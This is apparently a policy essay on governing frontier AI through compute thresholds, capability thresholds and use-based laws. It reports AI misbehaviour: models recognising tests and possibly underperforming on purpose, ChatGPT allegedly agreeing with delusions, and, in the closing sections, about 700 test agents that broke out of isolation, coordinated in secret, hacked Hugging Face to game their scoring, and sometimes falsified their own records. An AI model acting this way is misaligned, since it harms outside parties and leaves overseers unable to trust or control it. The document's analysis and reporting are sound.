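| Ho and colleagues | Models of 2012–2023 | about 2.8-fold | 4.4 × 10^24 |
| Epoch AI | All training, best guess | 10-fold | 10^23 |
| MIRI | Models of 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold | 2.4 × 10^22 to 4.6 × 10^20 |

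The last figure in the table is hard to believe. A single A100 chip at top speed would perform that many operations in about two and a half weeks, and no known model trained with so little compute is close to the frontier. The highest rates may be accurate for a short burst of progress, but they can't have continued for three years.

The estimates disagree partly because they cover different stages of training. Ho and colleagues looked at pretraining, the first large run, in which a model learns to predict text. MIRI's estimate also includes post-training, the later stages that teach the model to follow instructions and solve problems. Those stages improved very quickly between 2023 and 2025. Patel and Han looked only at pretraining, and suspect that carefully selecting data matters less for large models than for the small ones they tested.

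The efficiency gain from a new design can also depend on the size of the training run. Epoch AI describes an experiment that compared the transformer, the design behind nearly all chatbots, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 FLOP, far beyond the range of the experiment, gives a gain of more than 20,000-fold. If this is roughly right, some of the progress that seems to come from new ideas comes from a few old ones that help more as training runs get larger.

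### OpenAI's loss record

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist released a new kind of evidence, the company's record of pretraining loss, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining loss is a model's average error in predicting text it didn't see in training. OpenAI measured it on text from its own code.

Two days later the evaluation group METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis of the 13 models in the record. It reports that the logarithmic measure of loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. Normally each tenfold increase in compute reduces loss by less than the one before, so steady growth in compute should make loss fall more slowly over time.

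If better methods produced most of the acceleration, older estimates of algorithmic progress are too low for 2026, and fixed thresholds are becoming less reliable at identifying the most capable models faster than the worked example suggests. A rapid increase in training compute would also reduce loss, but a threshold would detect that increase. The loss figures combine the two effects, so nobody can calculate the rate of algorithmic progress from them without knowing how much compute was used to train each model.

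The LessWrong forum commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, attributes the steep part of the curve to OpenAI catching up, and expects the curve to flatten. In gw's account, OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, solved the problem around March 2026, and could then apply two years of accumulated research and a lot of unused computing power at once. This seems plausible, though one company's record over nine months is too little to settle it. The philosopher Toby Ord has also suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that OpenAI tested its models on a fairly small amount of text.

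The flat part of the loss curve is at least as big a problem for compute thresholds. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. GPT-5.2 was far more capable, so nearly all of the improvement must have come after pretraining.

### Compute spent after training

Much of that improvement came from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov) estimates that, among models anyone can download, capability at a given pretraining loss improves about half as fast as the capability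 of the best models, with a range of 35% to 75%.

Reinforcement learning is still training, so both the EU and California count its compute. Inference compute is different. o3 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, and more steps often mean a better answer. Take a model with 70 billion parameters and suppose it needs 500 tokens for a short answer. At two operations per parameter per token, that takes

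2 × (70 × 10^9) × 500 = 7 × 10^13 FLOP

If the model instead reasons for 50,000 tokens, makes 100 separate attempts and picks the best, the total is 7 × 10^17 operations, ten thousand times as much. This is still only about a nine-millionth of the compute used to train the 70-billion-parameter Llama. A user can therefore apply far more compute to a hard question without coming near a training threshold, and no existing threshold counts that compute anyway.

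Ansari gives a hypothetical case in which heavy use of inference lets a model trained with 10^24 FLOP do what would otherwise take 10^26. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up on three of four measures around the time reasoning models arrived, but it can't separate the effects of inference, reinforcement learning and reasoning steps, because developers adopted them within the same few months. The fourth measure, which allowed models only five attempts at writing working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

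The cost of inference limits this problem somewhat, because someone has to pay it every time the model answers, while a developer pays for training once. Ord argues that this will be a lasting economic burden, but Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* responds that the price of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly. Barnett writes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while a cluster of a few can run it. But he thinks that if dangerous abilities needed a lot of inference, only large and visible data centres could supply it.

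### DeepSeek and the reuse of existing models

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 within months of o1's release. DeepSeek built R1 on its earlier model V3, which took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026). That is a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. Two years earlier, GPT-4 had taken about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, more than six times as much. One of the most discussed models of 2025 was therefore well below both thresholds, although the European Commission could have designated it anyway once the rules applied.

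DeepSeek then used distillation to pass on some of R1's ability. It took existing models from Alibaba and Meta, with up to 70 billion parameters, and trained them further on about 800,000 examples generated largely with R1. If an example averages 5,000 tokens, one pass through them with the largest model takes

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (4 × 10^9) ≈ 1.7 × 10^21 FLOP

This is less than 1/3,000 of the compute used to train the original Llama. The Commission would hold DeepSeek responsible as the provider of the resulting model only if the share reached one-third.

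Distillation can save a lot of compute even without a modern reasoning model. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the compute. However, every distilled model needs a teacher that somebody has already trained. A threshold that covers the teacher gives a regulator one chance to require protection against copying, or tests of what a student could learn from it. That doesn't help with teachers that are already public or that were below the threshold, as V3 was.

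Spreading a training run over many sites doesn't change the total number of operations, so a company that reports honestly still has to count them all, but it makes companies that don't harder to find. Rahman concludes that rules on training runs need to come with registration rules for computing clusters, which should consider memory as well as speed. Barnett notes that, for now, most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. Scattered training is therefore more of a threat to a strict cap than to a duty of disclosure, which gives companies much less reason to hide.

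### Hooker's critique of 2024

Many of these problems were foreseeable. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, who led the AI company Cohere's research laboratory at the time, called the existing thresholds shortsighted and "likely to fail to mitigate risk". She argued that the relationship between compute and risk changes too fast for a fixed number, and that no government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26.

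Hooker first noted that the best score among models of up to 13 billion parameters on a public leaderboard had risen from about 39% to 77% in two years, and that Llama 3 8B easily beat Falcon 180B, which has more than twenty times as many parameters. These comparisons are stronger evidence against limits on size than against limits on compute, since a small model can take a great deal of compute to train, as Qwen3-8B did. But Hooker also argued that better data, distillation and inference were replacing training compute, and she cited an estimate that techniques applied after training gave a 5- to 20-fold gain.

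Events have mostly supported her. OpenAI released its first reasoning model two months after her paper, DeepSeek followed, and Anthropic's disclosure suggests that even some leading models stay below the American threshold. Patel and Han's experiment also supports her emphasis on data. She warned that a threshold set too low would catch too many models and one set too high would become "decorative". The EU's threshold has proved somewhat too low, and California's too high.

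Her complaint that the laws didn't say how to count FLOP was fair in 2024, but regulators have partly dealt with it. The Commission's guidelines now cover synthetic data and fine-tuning, and SB 53 counts the compute used for later changes to a model. She also found a loophole in the lower threshold that Biden's order set for biological models. A developer could keep biological sequences just under half of the training data and face the general threshold instead. The order ended before anyone could see whether developers would do this.

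She was less successful in predicting where progress would come from. She thought the next big gain in efficiency would probably need an entirely different architecture (basic design). But Epoch AI observes that GPT-2, from 2019, and DeepSeek-V3 don't look very different as algorithms, despite an enormous difference in efficiency. Larger training runs are also still valuable. If gw is right, some of OpenAI's rapid progress in 2026 came from finally managing to scale up again.

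Hooker would replace the fixed compute threshold with a percentile. Each year, regulators would look closely at the top 5% to 10% of models, ranked by an index that combines compute with tests for relevant dangers. She compares this to the EU's poverty line, which is 60% of the median income and so moves as incomes rise. She thinks fixed limits work better for things that hardly change, such as the birth weight below which a baby needs extra care.

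A percentile threshold would guarantee a steady supply of models to examine, which would help new safety institutes gain experience. But somebody would have to measure all the other models too, which is a lot of work to impose on developers who pose little risk. And as with a threshold tied to the largest run, a model that can help somebody make a pathogen could fall below the threshold as better models appear, even though it would be no less dangerous.

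### The case for keeping compute as a first filter

Defenders of thresholds can accept most of this evidence, because a first filter only has to separate the models that might be dangerous from the great majority that aren't. It can do that without ranking the leading models correctly. Compute has become a poor way to rank them. GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5, so a regulator who went by compute alone would have ranked the older model higher. But Rahman estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, so both were well above 10^25.

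In mid-2025, the models on Epoch AI's list of those trained with more than 10^25 FLOP came from just 12 developers. A threshold of 10^24 FLOP would have included DeepSeek-V3 and still covered only 50 to 100 of the many thousands of published models. That threshold would be too low to justify a ban or an expensive audit, but reasonable for requiring a short report.

The case for compute thresholds is also stronger because efficiency gains depend on scale. If new methods work best in very large runs, a developer with little compute gets less from them than the average rate of improvement suggests. The leading companies use the new methods too, with far more compute, so they will usually reach a dangerous ability first. A threshold that covers them gives a government some warning before everyone else catches up, though perhaps only a year or two.

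Legislators can also update the compute threshold or combine it with other measures. Ansari summarises two defences of this approach. Erben and colleagues propose a procedure for measuring compute under the EU's AI Act and revising the threshold, but treat inference as an unsolved problem. Pistillo and colleagues think thresholds are practical as long as regulators also test models and monitor them after release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) instead defines frontier AI by performance, counting any general-purpose model that is no more than a year behind the best. That definition would include an efficient model like R1 regardless of its compute, but someone has to test a model to know whether it qualifies.

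How long compute remains useful as a filter depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, which is the number researchers know least well. A government might start with a reporting threshold of 10^24 FLOP and lower it as better methods reduce the compute needed for the same performance. If that compute halves every eight months, the threshold falls to about 1.25 × 10^23 FLOP after two years. A run of that size costs almost $90,000 at the rental price Heim and Koessler used, which is still more than most hobbyists can afford. If the compute needed falls tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, the threshold drops to 10^22 FLOP over the same period, and a run costs about $7,000. Many students and small firms would then have to report their training runs, so compute would no longer be much of a filter.

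## Thresholds based on what a model can do

If better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a dangerous ability, lawmakers could base the threshold on the ability instead of on compute. Hooker expects compute thresholds to fail, while Heim and Koessler defend them as a first filter, but all three want regulators to test models for dangerous abilities.

Capability thresholds already exist, mostly in the voluntary safety frameworks of AI companies. Anthropic published the first of these frameworks in September 2023, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts 11 other companies that have adopted similar ones. Each framework specifies a dangerous ability, how to determine whether a model has it, and the safeguards required if it does. Under the 2025 text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, for example, the company could release a model only if the model's abilities were far enough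 below the threshold or the stronger safeguards were already in place.

### Two thresholds for biology

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) defines two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2, by who a model would help and with what.

A model reaches CB-1, the threshold for known weapons, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage. The safeguards include classifiers (separate programs that screen questions and answers for dangerous content), rewards for outsiders who find ways around the classifiers, and protection of the model's parameters against theft.

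The CB-2 threshold concerns new weapons with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19. A model reaches this threshold if a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds. The safeguards then have to cover a wider range of biological work.

Anthropic switched on the CB-1 safeguards in May 2025. It treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 in the model's system card, the report published with it in September 2026. CB-2 has been harder to judge. Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2 but that this was "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It concluded with "some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 also fell short, and in November 2026 it reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.2.

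The evidence on Mythos 5.2, quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), came partly from specialists who had 16 hours to complete a research task with the model's help. One task involved bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria and not people, and the other rare earths. Graders thought the work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in time without the model. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overrate the novelty of small changes to existing work.

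Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2, but he complains that nobody outside Anthropic knows what result would have crossed it. Anthropic admits that it can't specify in advance which tests will settle whether a model has crossed it. Experts therefore have to judge whether a model fits CB-2's written description. People can disagree about how to count FLOP too, but once they agree on a method, anyone with the figures can tell whether a model is above 10^25.

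### Tests that models outgrow

Test scores can become outdated even faster than compute figures. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan and colleagues, 2025) introduced a very hard test of reasoning across many disciplines, on which the best model scored 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2%. Fable could use tools, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable, but the test clearly has much less room left to measure improvement. The test's makers have also issued a refined version with 1,000 questions, on which the testing company Artificial Analysis measured Opus 5.5 at 68% in October 2026.

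If a legislature had set a trigger at 50% on this exam in early 2025, no model would have come close, and less than two years later the leading ones would be well past it. This is a problem because a score on a general exam is weak evidence of whether a model can help somebody make a weapon. If models did become dangerous at 50%, every model above that score would need the safeguards, however common such models were.

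Biology tests have a similar problem. Anthropic (2026) said in announcing the third version of its policy that its models now passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly and easily. A model that fails an easy test probably can't do the harder, dangerous work, so these tests were useful for ruling out danger while models still failed them. A model that passes may or may not be able to do that work, since someone can know a lot about viruses and still be unable to build one. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure as they improve.

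### The trial with 153 novices

A more direct method is to test whether people do better with a model than without it. Hong and colleagues did this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks.

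The trial is good evidence against inferring how dangerous a model is directly from its score on a written test. It is weaker evidence that the models were harmless, because a trial of this size could miss a modest benefit. It also provides little evidence about CB-2, which concerns trained teams.

Anthropic had switched on its CB-1 safeguards at about the time those models came out. By the trial's measure it acted early, and Anthropic describes its approach in unclear cases as precautionary. Acting early is easy to defend when the safeguards are classifiers and better security, which the company says it could add at reasonable cost, but it would be much harder to defend if crossing the threshold meant a ban.

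The trial was also slow, and companies had released better models by the time Hong and colleagues published. Anthropic had the same problem with a laboratory trial it supported. It reported that the results were ambiguous and that more powerful models were available before such studies finished. A regulator deciding about a model due out next month can therefore use quick tests that models already pass or careful trials of models that are no longer the best, and neither is a very good basis for the decision.

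### How Anthropic rewrote its thresholds

Anthropic issued seven new versions of its policy between March 2025 and July 2026. The biggest change came in February 2026 with version 3.0. Earlier versions committed the company to keeping the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic doesn't promise to carry out the industry-wide measures if other companies don't.

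Anthropic gave several reasons. It had found fixed capability levels "far more ambiguous" than it expected, which made it hard to persuade others that a model had become dangerous. Governments had moved slowly. Some safeguards for later levels, such as protecting a model from the best-equipped intelligence agencies, might be impossible for one company to provide. It also argued that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. GovAI thought it better to be honest about these constraints than to keep commitments the company wouldn't follow, but said the overall effect would depend on what Anthropic and its competitors did next.

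A smaller change in May 2026 may matter more for the use of such thresholds in law. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record from ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, shows that the CB-2 threshold used to concern assistance to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Under version 3.3, a model meets the threshold only if it could replace a world-leading specialist from start to finish. Anthropic called this a clarification, but it also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", which might well have met the old threshold.

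In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz thinks the new wording describes a reasonable main scenario but leaves out other routes to a new weapon. He expects AI companies to change a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that looks harmless, and to act anyway if a model looks dangerous without crossing it. He credits Anthropic and OpenAI with good release decisions so far, but objects that a commitment made in advance is supposed to hold even when a company is rushing a release and has strong incentives to find excuses to break it.

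Anthropic can correct a bad threshold in weeks, whereas officials took years to correct some of the export limits on computers. But Anthropic also decides what counts as a correction. Putting the threshold into law would take that decision away from the developer, though legislators would then have to define an ability that Anthropic's own specialists have struggled to define.

A threshold also does no good if the safeguards it triggers aren't running. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers did not cover 133 million exchanges with its contractors over 11 months, until April 2026. The public knows about this because Anthropic disclosed it.

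### Models that recognise a test

A test of a model's ability depends on the model's cooperation, unlike a count of the operations used to train it, and models increasingly show signs of recognizing when they are being tested. OpenAI found more such signs in GPT-6.2 Astra than in earlier models, according to the system card that Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility that this awareness is "more prevalent than we believe" among the limitations of its risk assessment.

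A model that recognises a test may deliberately do badly, perhaps because a high score would lead to restrictions. Recognising the test doesn't in itself make the result unreliable, since the model can still do its best. Anthropic argues that its present models are poor at hiding what they can do, and Mowshowitz thinks this is probably true for now. He adds that most of the evidence comes from tests, which a model that was good at hiding its abilities might also recognise.

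### A single score as a trigger

One way around tests that fill up is to combine many of them. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, estimates a capability for every model and a difficulty for every benchmark, and fits both to the scores on record. In simplified form:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (capability − difficulty)))

The number s describes how sharply scores rise with capability on that benchmark. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If s is 1, a model two points above the difficulty should score 88%, one three points above 95%, and one five points above 99%. A two-point gain therefore adds 38 percentage points to a score of 50% but only about 4 to a score of 95%, which is easy to miss. When models score near the top of a benchmark, the index can switch to harder ones without changing its scale, as long as people keep writing them.

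Anthropic uses overall capability as a trigger in its threshold for automated AI research. A model can cross that threshold by being able to replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other way to cross it is for progress in overall capabilities to double in speed, with AI's own research plausibly responsible for much of the increase. Doubling here means two years' progress in one. If developers normally use three times as much compute each year and get three times as much from it, a normal year brings a ninefold gain, and a doubled year brings

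9 × 9 = 81-fold

Because this trigger measures speed against a past baseline, it doesn't become outdated just because models improve. But it has already proved hard to apply. The public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report said that AI had sped up the company's research less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version expressed less certainty, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

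*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's wider study put progress since October 2025 at about twice the earlier rate, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. A few days later Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 did not trigger the threshold either, and Mowshowitz objected strongly. The range is too wide for either side to prove its case, and a trigger of exactly 2 is more precise than the measurement. A regulator could deal with this by putting the burden of proof on the developer, as the American rule for chip foundries did by presuming that a chip was an AI chip until somebody showed otherwise.

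A composite score can also hide the ability that matters. Anthropic's internal Model 2 scores only 1.5 points higher than Mythos 5 on the company's own version of the index, which Mowshowitz estimates is about a month's progress. But on a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. He guesses that Anthropic built it for research and not for general skills. A general index could also miss a specialised biology model, so it is better for deciding which developers deserve attention than whether a model is dangerous.

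### Who checks the result

Most of what outsiders know about these thresholds comes from the companies that set them. When METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1 before its release, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. METR had ten working days to run a few tests of its own, and Anthropic could edit the summary. Anthropic could also veto *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), though it removed nothing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, which Anthropic removed because it might help competitors.

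METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic more than once. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company's February report did not adequately support its finding of very low risk. But such reviews depend on Anthropic's permission, and another company could refuse. Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice on the lowest of four levels of assurance. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do that. They also warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as the model and the software around it change.

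In principle, a model's compute is easier to check than its capabilities, but governments mostly have to rely on what developers report for both, so the advantage is smaller in practice.

The difference in timing is harder to remove. Once there is a model to test, someone could steal its parameters, and staff may already be using it. Testing unfinished versions at set points during training would shorten the delay. But a law requiring these tests would still need a measure available before any testing, such as compute or spending, to determine which developers had to run them.

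## Laws on particular uses: hiring software, chatbots and a break-in during testing

Compute and capability thresholds both apply to a model before anyone puts it to a particular use. Chollet preferred rules on harmful applications. New York City has had a pure example of such a rule since 2023, covering software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote.

### New York's rule on hiring software

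New York City passed Local Law 144 in December 2021 and began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary on its website and give candidates ten business days' notice (N'dure, *NYC Local Law 144*). Fines start at $500. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* calls the law one of the first in the world to require an independent audit of this kind. Applicants can ask for another method of assessment, but the city's rules don't oblige the employer to provide one.

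The law covers any computational process that comes from machine learning, statistical modelling or data analytics, regardless of the model's size, so it applies to a simple scoring formula as well as to the largest language model.

The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group

If the software passes 60 of 200 men and 40 of 200 women on to an interview, the selection rates are 30% and 20%, and the ratio for women is about 0.67. In American discrimination cases, a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. The employer must publish the ratio but can keep using the software unless another law prohibits it.

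*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, a 2024 paper on AI auditing, notes that the rules let auditors decide what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An audit can also leave out some past periods if the omission is disclosed. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who built software to carry out these audits, discuss problems with the data, the groups that the tests include and the ratio itself.

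### Employers decide whether the law covers them

An employer first has to decide whether the law applies to its software. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* explains that the tool must substantially assist or replace a human decision, so a program that only stores CVs doesn't count. The city's rules narrow this further to employers that rely only on the software's score, give the score more weight than any other factor, or let it overrule a conclusion reached another way.

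Suppose a company bases 40% of its decision on the software's score and 30% on each of two interviews. The law applies because the score has the most weight. If the company changes the weights to 30%, 35% and 35%, it no longer needs an audit, even though it still uses the same software to rate the same people. This change is easier to make than Nvidia's, which had to redesign a chip to get under an export limit.

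This makes it hard to tell whether employers are obeying the law. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for the required documents at 391 employers, much as an applicant might. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Some of the others were probably breaking the law, but some may have used no such software or decided that the law didn't cover theirs, and an outsider can't tell which. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The software may be mostly fair, or employers with worse results may have found a reason not to publish them.

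The state's comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, audited the city's enforcement in December 2025. His staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches, while the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Thirty-two companies are too few to estimate how many employers in the city break the law, but the gap between the two counts reflects badly on the department. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the auditors called enforcement "ineffective", partly because the department's reviews were inaccurate.

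The comptroller's announcement, which the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, adds that the department had particular trouble spotting breaches when employers didn't disclose their use of AI. Applicants who don't know that software rejected them also have no reason to complain. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has promised to adopt most of the audit's recommendations.

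A compute threshold would do nothing about a biased scoring formula, so this record doesn't support adopting one. The city could also fix much of the weakness, for example by requiring large employers to declare whether they use such software and, if they think the law doesn't apply, to explain why. But part of the difficulty comes with any rule on uses. New York has to monitor a great many employers, and national authorities will face the same problem on a larger scale when the EU's high-risk rules begin.

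### Chatbots and the list of uses

Local Law 144 can apply to a manager who pastes CVs into ChatGPT and follows its ranking of the candidates. In that case, the law regulates the manager and doesn't affect anything else ChatGPT does.

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. They argue that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that people would trust it. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports their claim that the chatbot then reinforced users' delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violent attacks. Florida had sued in June, and its attorney general also blames OpenAI for encouraging vulnerable people to kill themselves and for getting minors addicted to the chatbot. The states have yet to prove these claims.

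A list of regulated uses would deal badly with ChatGPT, because it has no single intended purpose. The first draft of the EU's AI Act ran into the same difficulty. In one conversation, a teenager can ask for help with algebra, ask about the dose of a medicine, and then talk about wanting to die. The EU's ban on nudification apps was easier to write because those apps do one identifiable thing.

Consumer protection law needs no list of uses, because it depends on whether a product behaves as the company told its customers it would. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the eight states accuse OpenAI of misleading people about ChatGPT's safety and failing to disclose known risks. This supports the premise that existing law already covers many harmful uses. The California Attorney General's *California AG's Legal Advisory on the Application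 of Existing Laws to AI* points out that the state deliberately wrote its Unfair Competition Law broadly, and that AI developers can also be liable under contract and tort law.

Product liability law concerns the design instead. A plaintiff can argue that the design is defective, that the company failed to warn people about it, or that the company was careless. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), a private suit in San Francisco, makes all three claims. Florida's suit combines several of them with claims of deceptive practices, fraud and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

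In Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance*, the law professor Robin Feldman says she thinks the core question in such cases is whether AI models are more like libraries or active advisers. She expects courts to weigh an alleged defect against what a fix would do to the product. For example, OpenAI could make ChatGPT refuse every medical question. That would prevent dangerous medical advice, but many people would lose useful information, and a court might well find that too great a loss. It is easier to fault a chatbot for agreeing with somebody's delusions, because a less agreeable one would still be good for nearly everything else.

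### What the states want from OpenAI

Ng could accept most of these claims. ChatGPT is a finished product that OpenAI supplies to the public, so in his analogy it is closer to the blender than to the motor. LeCun also counted GPT-4 as a product. A company that only published a model's parameters, for others to build chatbots with, would be closer to a supplier of motors.

The remedies are harder to confine to the application. A model's tendency to agree with people comes largely from its training, so OpenAI might have to retrain the model to remove it. Some of the states' demands go much further. Xinhua reports that they would restrict the development of self-improving models unless someone can demonstrate that the models' values align with human ones. In November a coalition of advocacy groups sued five leading AI companies to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups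 sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). If courts granted such requests, judges would impose something like the caps that Chollet opposed, without a legislature to decide where to set the limit.

OpenAI replied to the eight states that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. In August it had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, with parental controls. It also wanted policies for the whole industry and "not just one company". The protections address the claims about children better than those about deluded or violent adults. The argument for industry-wide policies is stronger, because a court order would bind only OpenAI, and courts in different states could make different demands.

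The money alone may not change much. Florida seeks up to $10,000 per violation, so even 1,000 violations would cost OpenAI at most $10 million. The total depends on what the court counts as a violation, and Florida also wants damages and a share of OpenAI's profits. *Eight States Sue OpenAI* describes the states' approach as a consumer protection "playbook" that won $942 million from Meta.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

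In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of its experimental models when agents running on them got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. ChatGPT has users, but no customer was involved here, and nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack another company.

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the records, two from METR and one from the safety group Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had found a way to communicate, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to still get a passing score. They seem to have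 attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, not to steal the answers. Some recognised that the attack was outside their task and took part anyway.

The investigation had limits. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at one week in July. OpenAI could remove confidential details from what they published. The three of them had far too much material to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts they assessed, the agents had falsified small parts of their own records. Still, OpenAI itself had announced the break-in on 21 July, and the main facts aren't in doubt.

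Other companies have had similar incidents. Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked into three organisations during testing, and Meta and Google also made disclosures, according to ABC News' *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026).

### Which laws could apply

A law covering only listed uses would not have applied to the break-in, because the agents weren't choosing job applicants or advising patients, and OpenAI wasn't offering anyone an application. A legislature could add cybersecurity testing to its list, but testing is a stage of development, so the legislature would then be regulating development while calling it a use.

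Federal hacking law looks more promising at first. Johnson (2026) writes in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that a person who did the same things would almost certainly face charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that the reports would read like a criminal indictment if someone replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee".

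But prosecutors have to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised, and no employee asked for the break-in. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not turn to the act in its current form. The lawyer Elimu Kajunju thinks that pleading ignorance becomes a weaker defence with repetition, because the first company could say it didn't know its models would do such a thing, but no company can say so after several incidents.

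The authorities don't seem eager to test that theory. ABC News reports that the FBI's director, Kash Patel, suggested the bureau would concentrate on people who create models to commit crimes. Mills (2026), in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*, reports that no prosecutor had brought charges by mid-October. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to extend the act to the operators of AI agents. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, also thinks Congress may need to step in.

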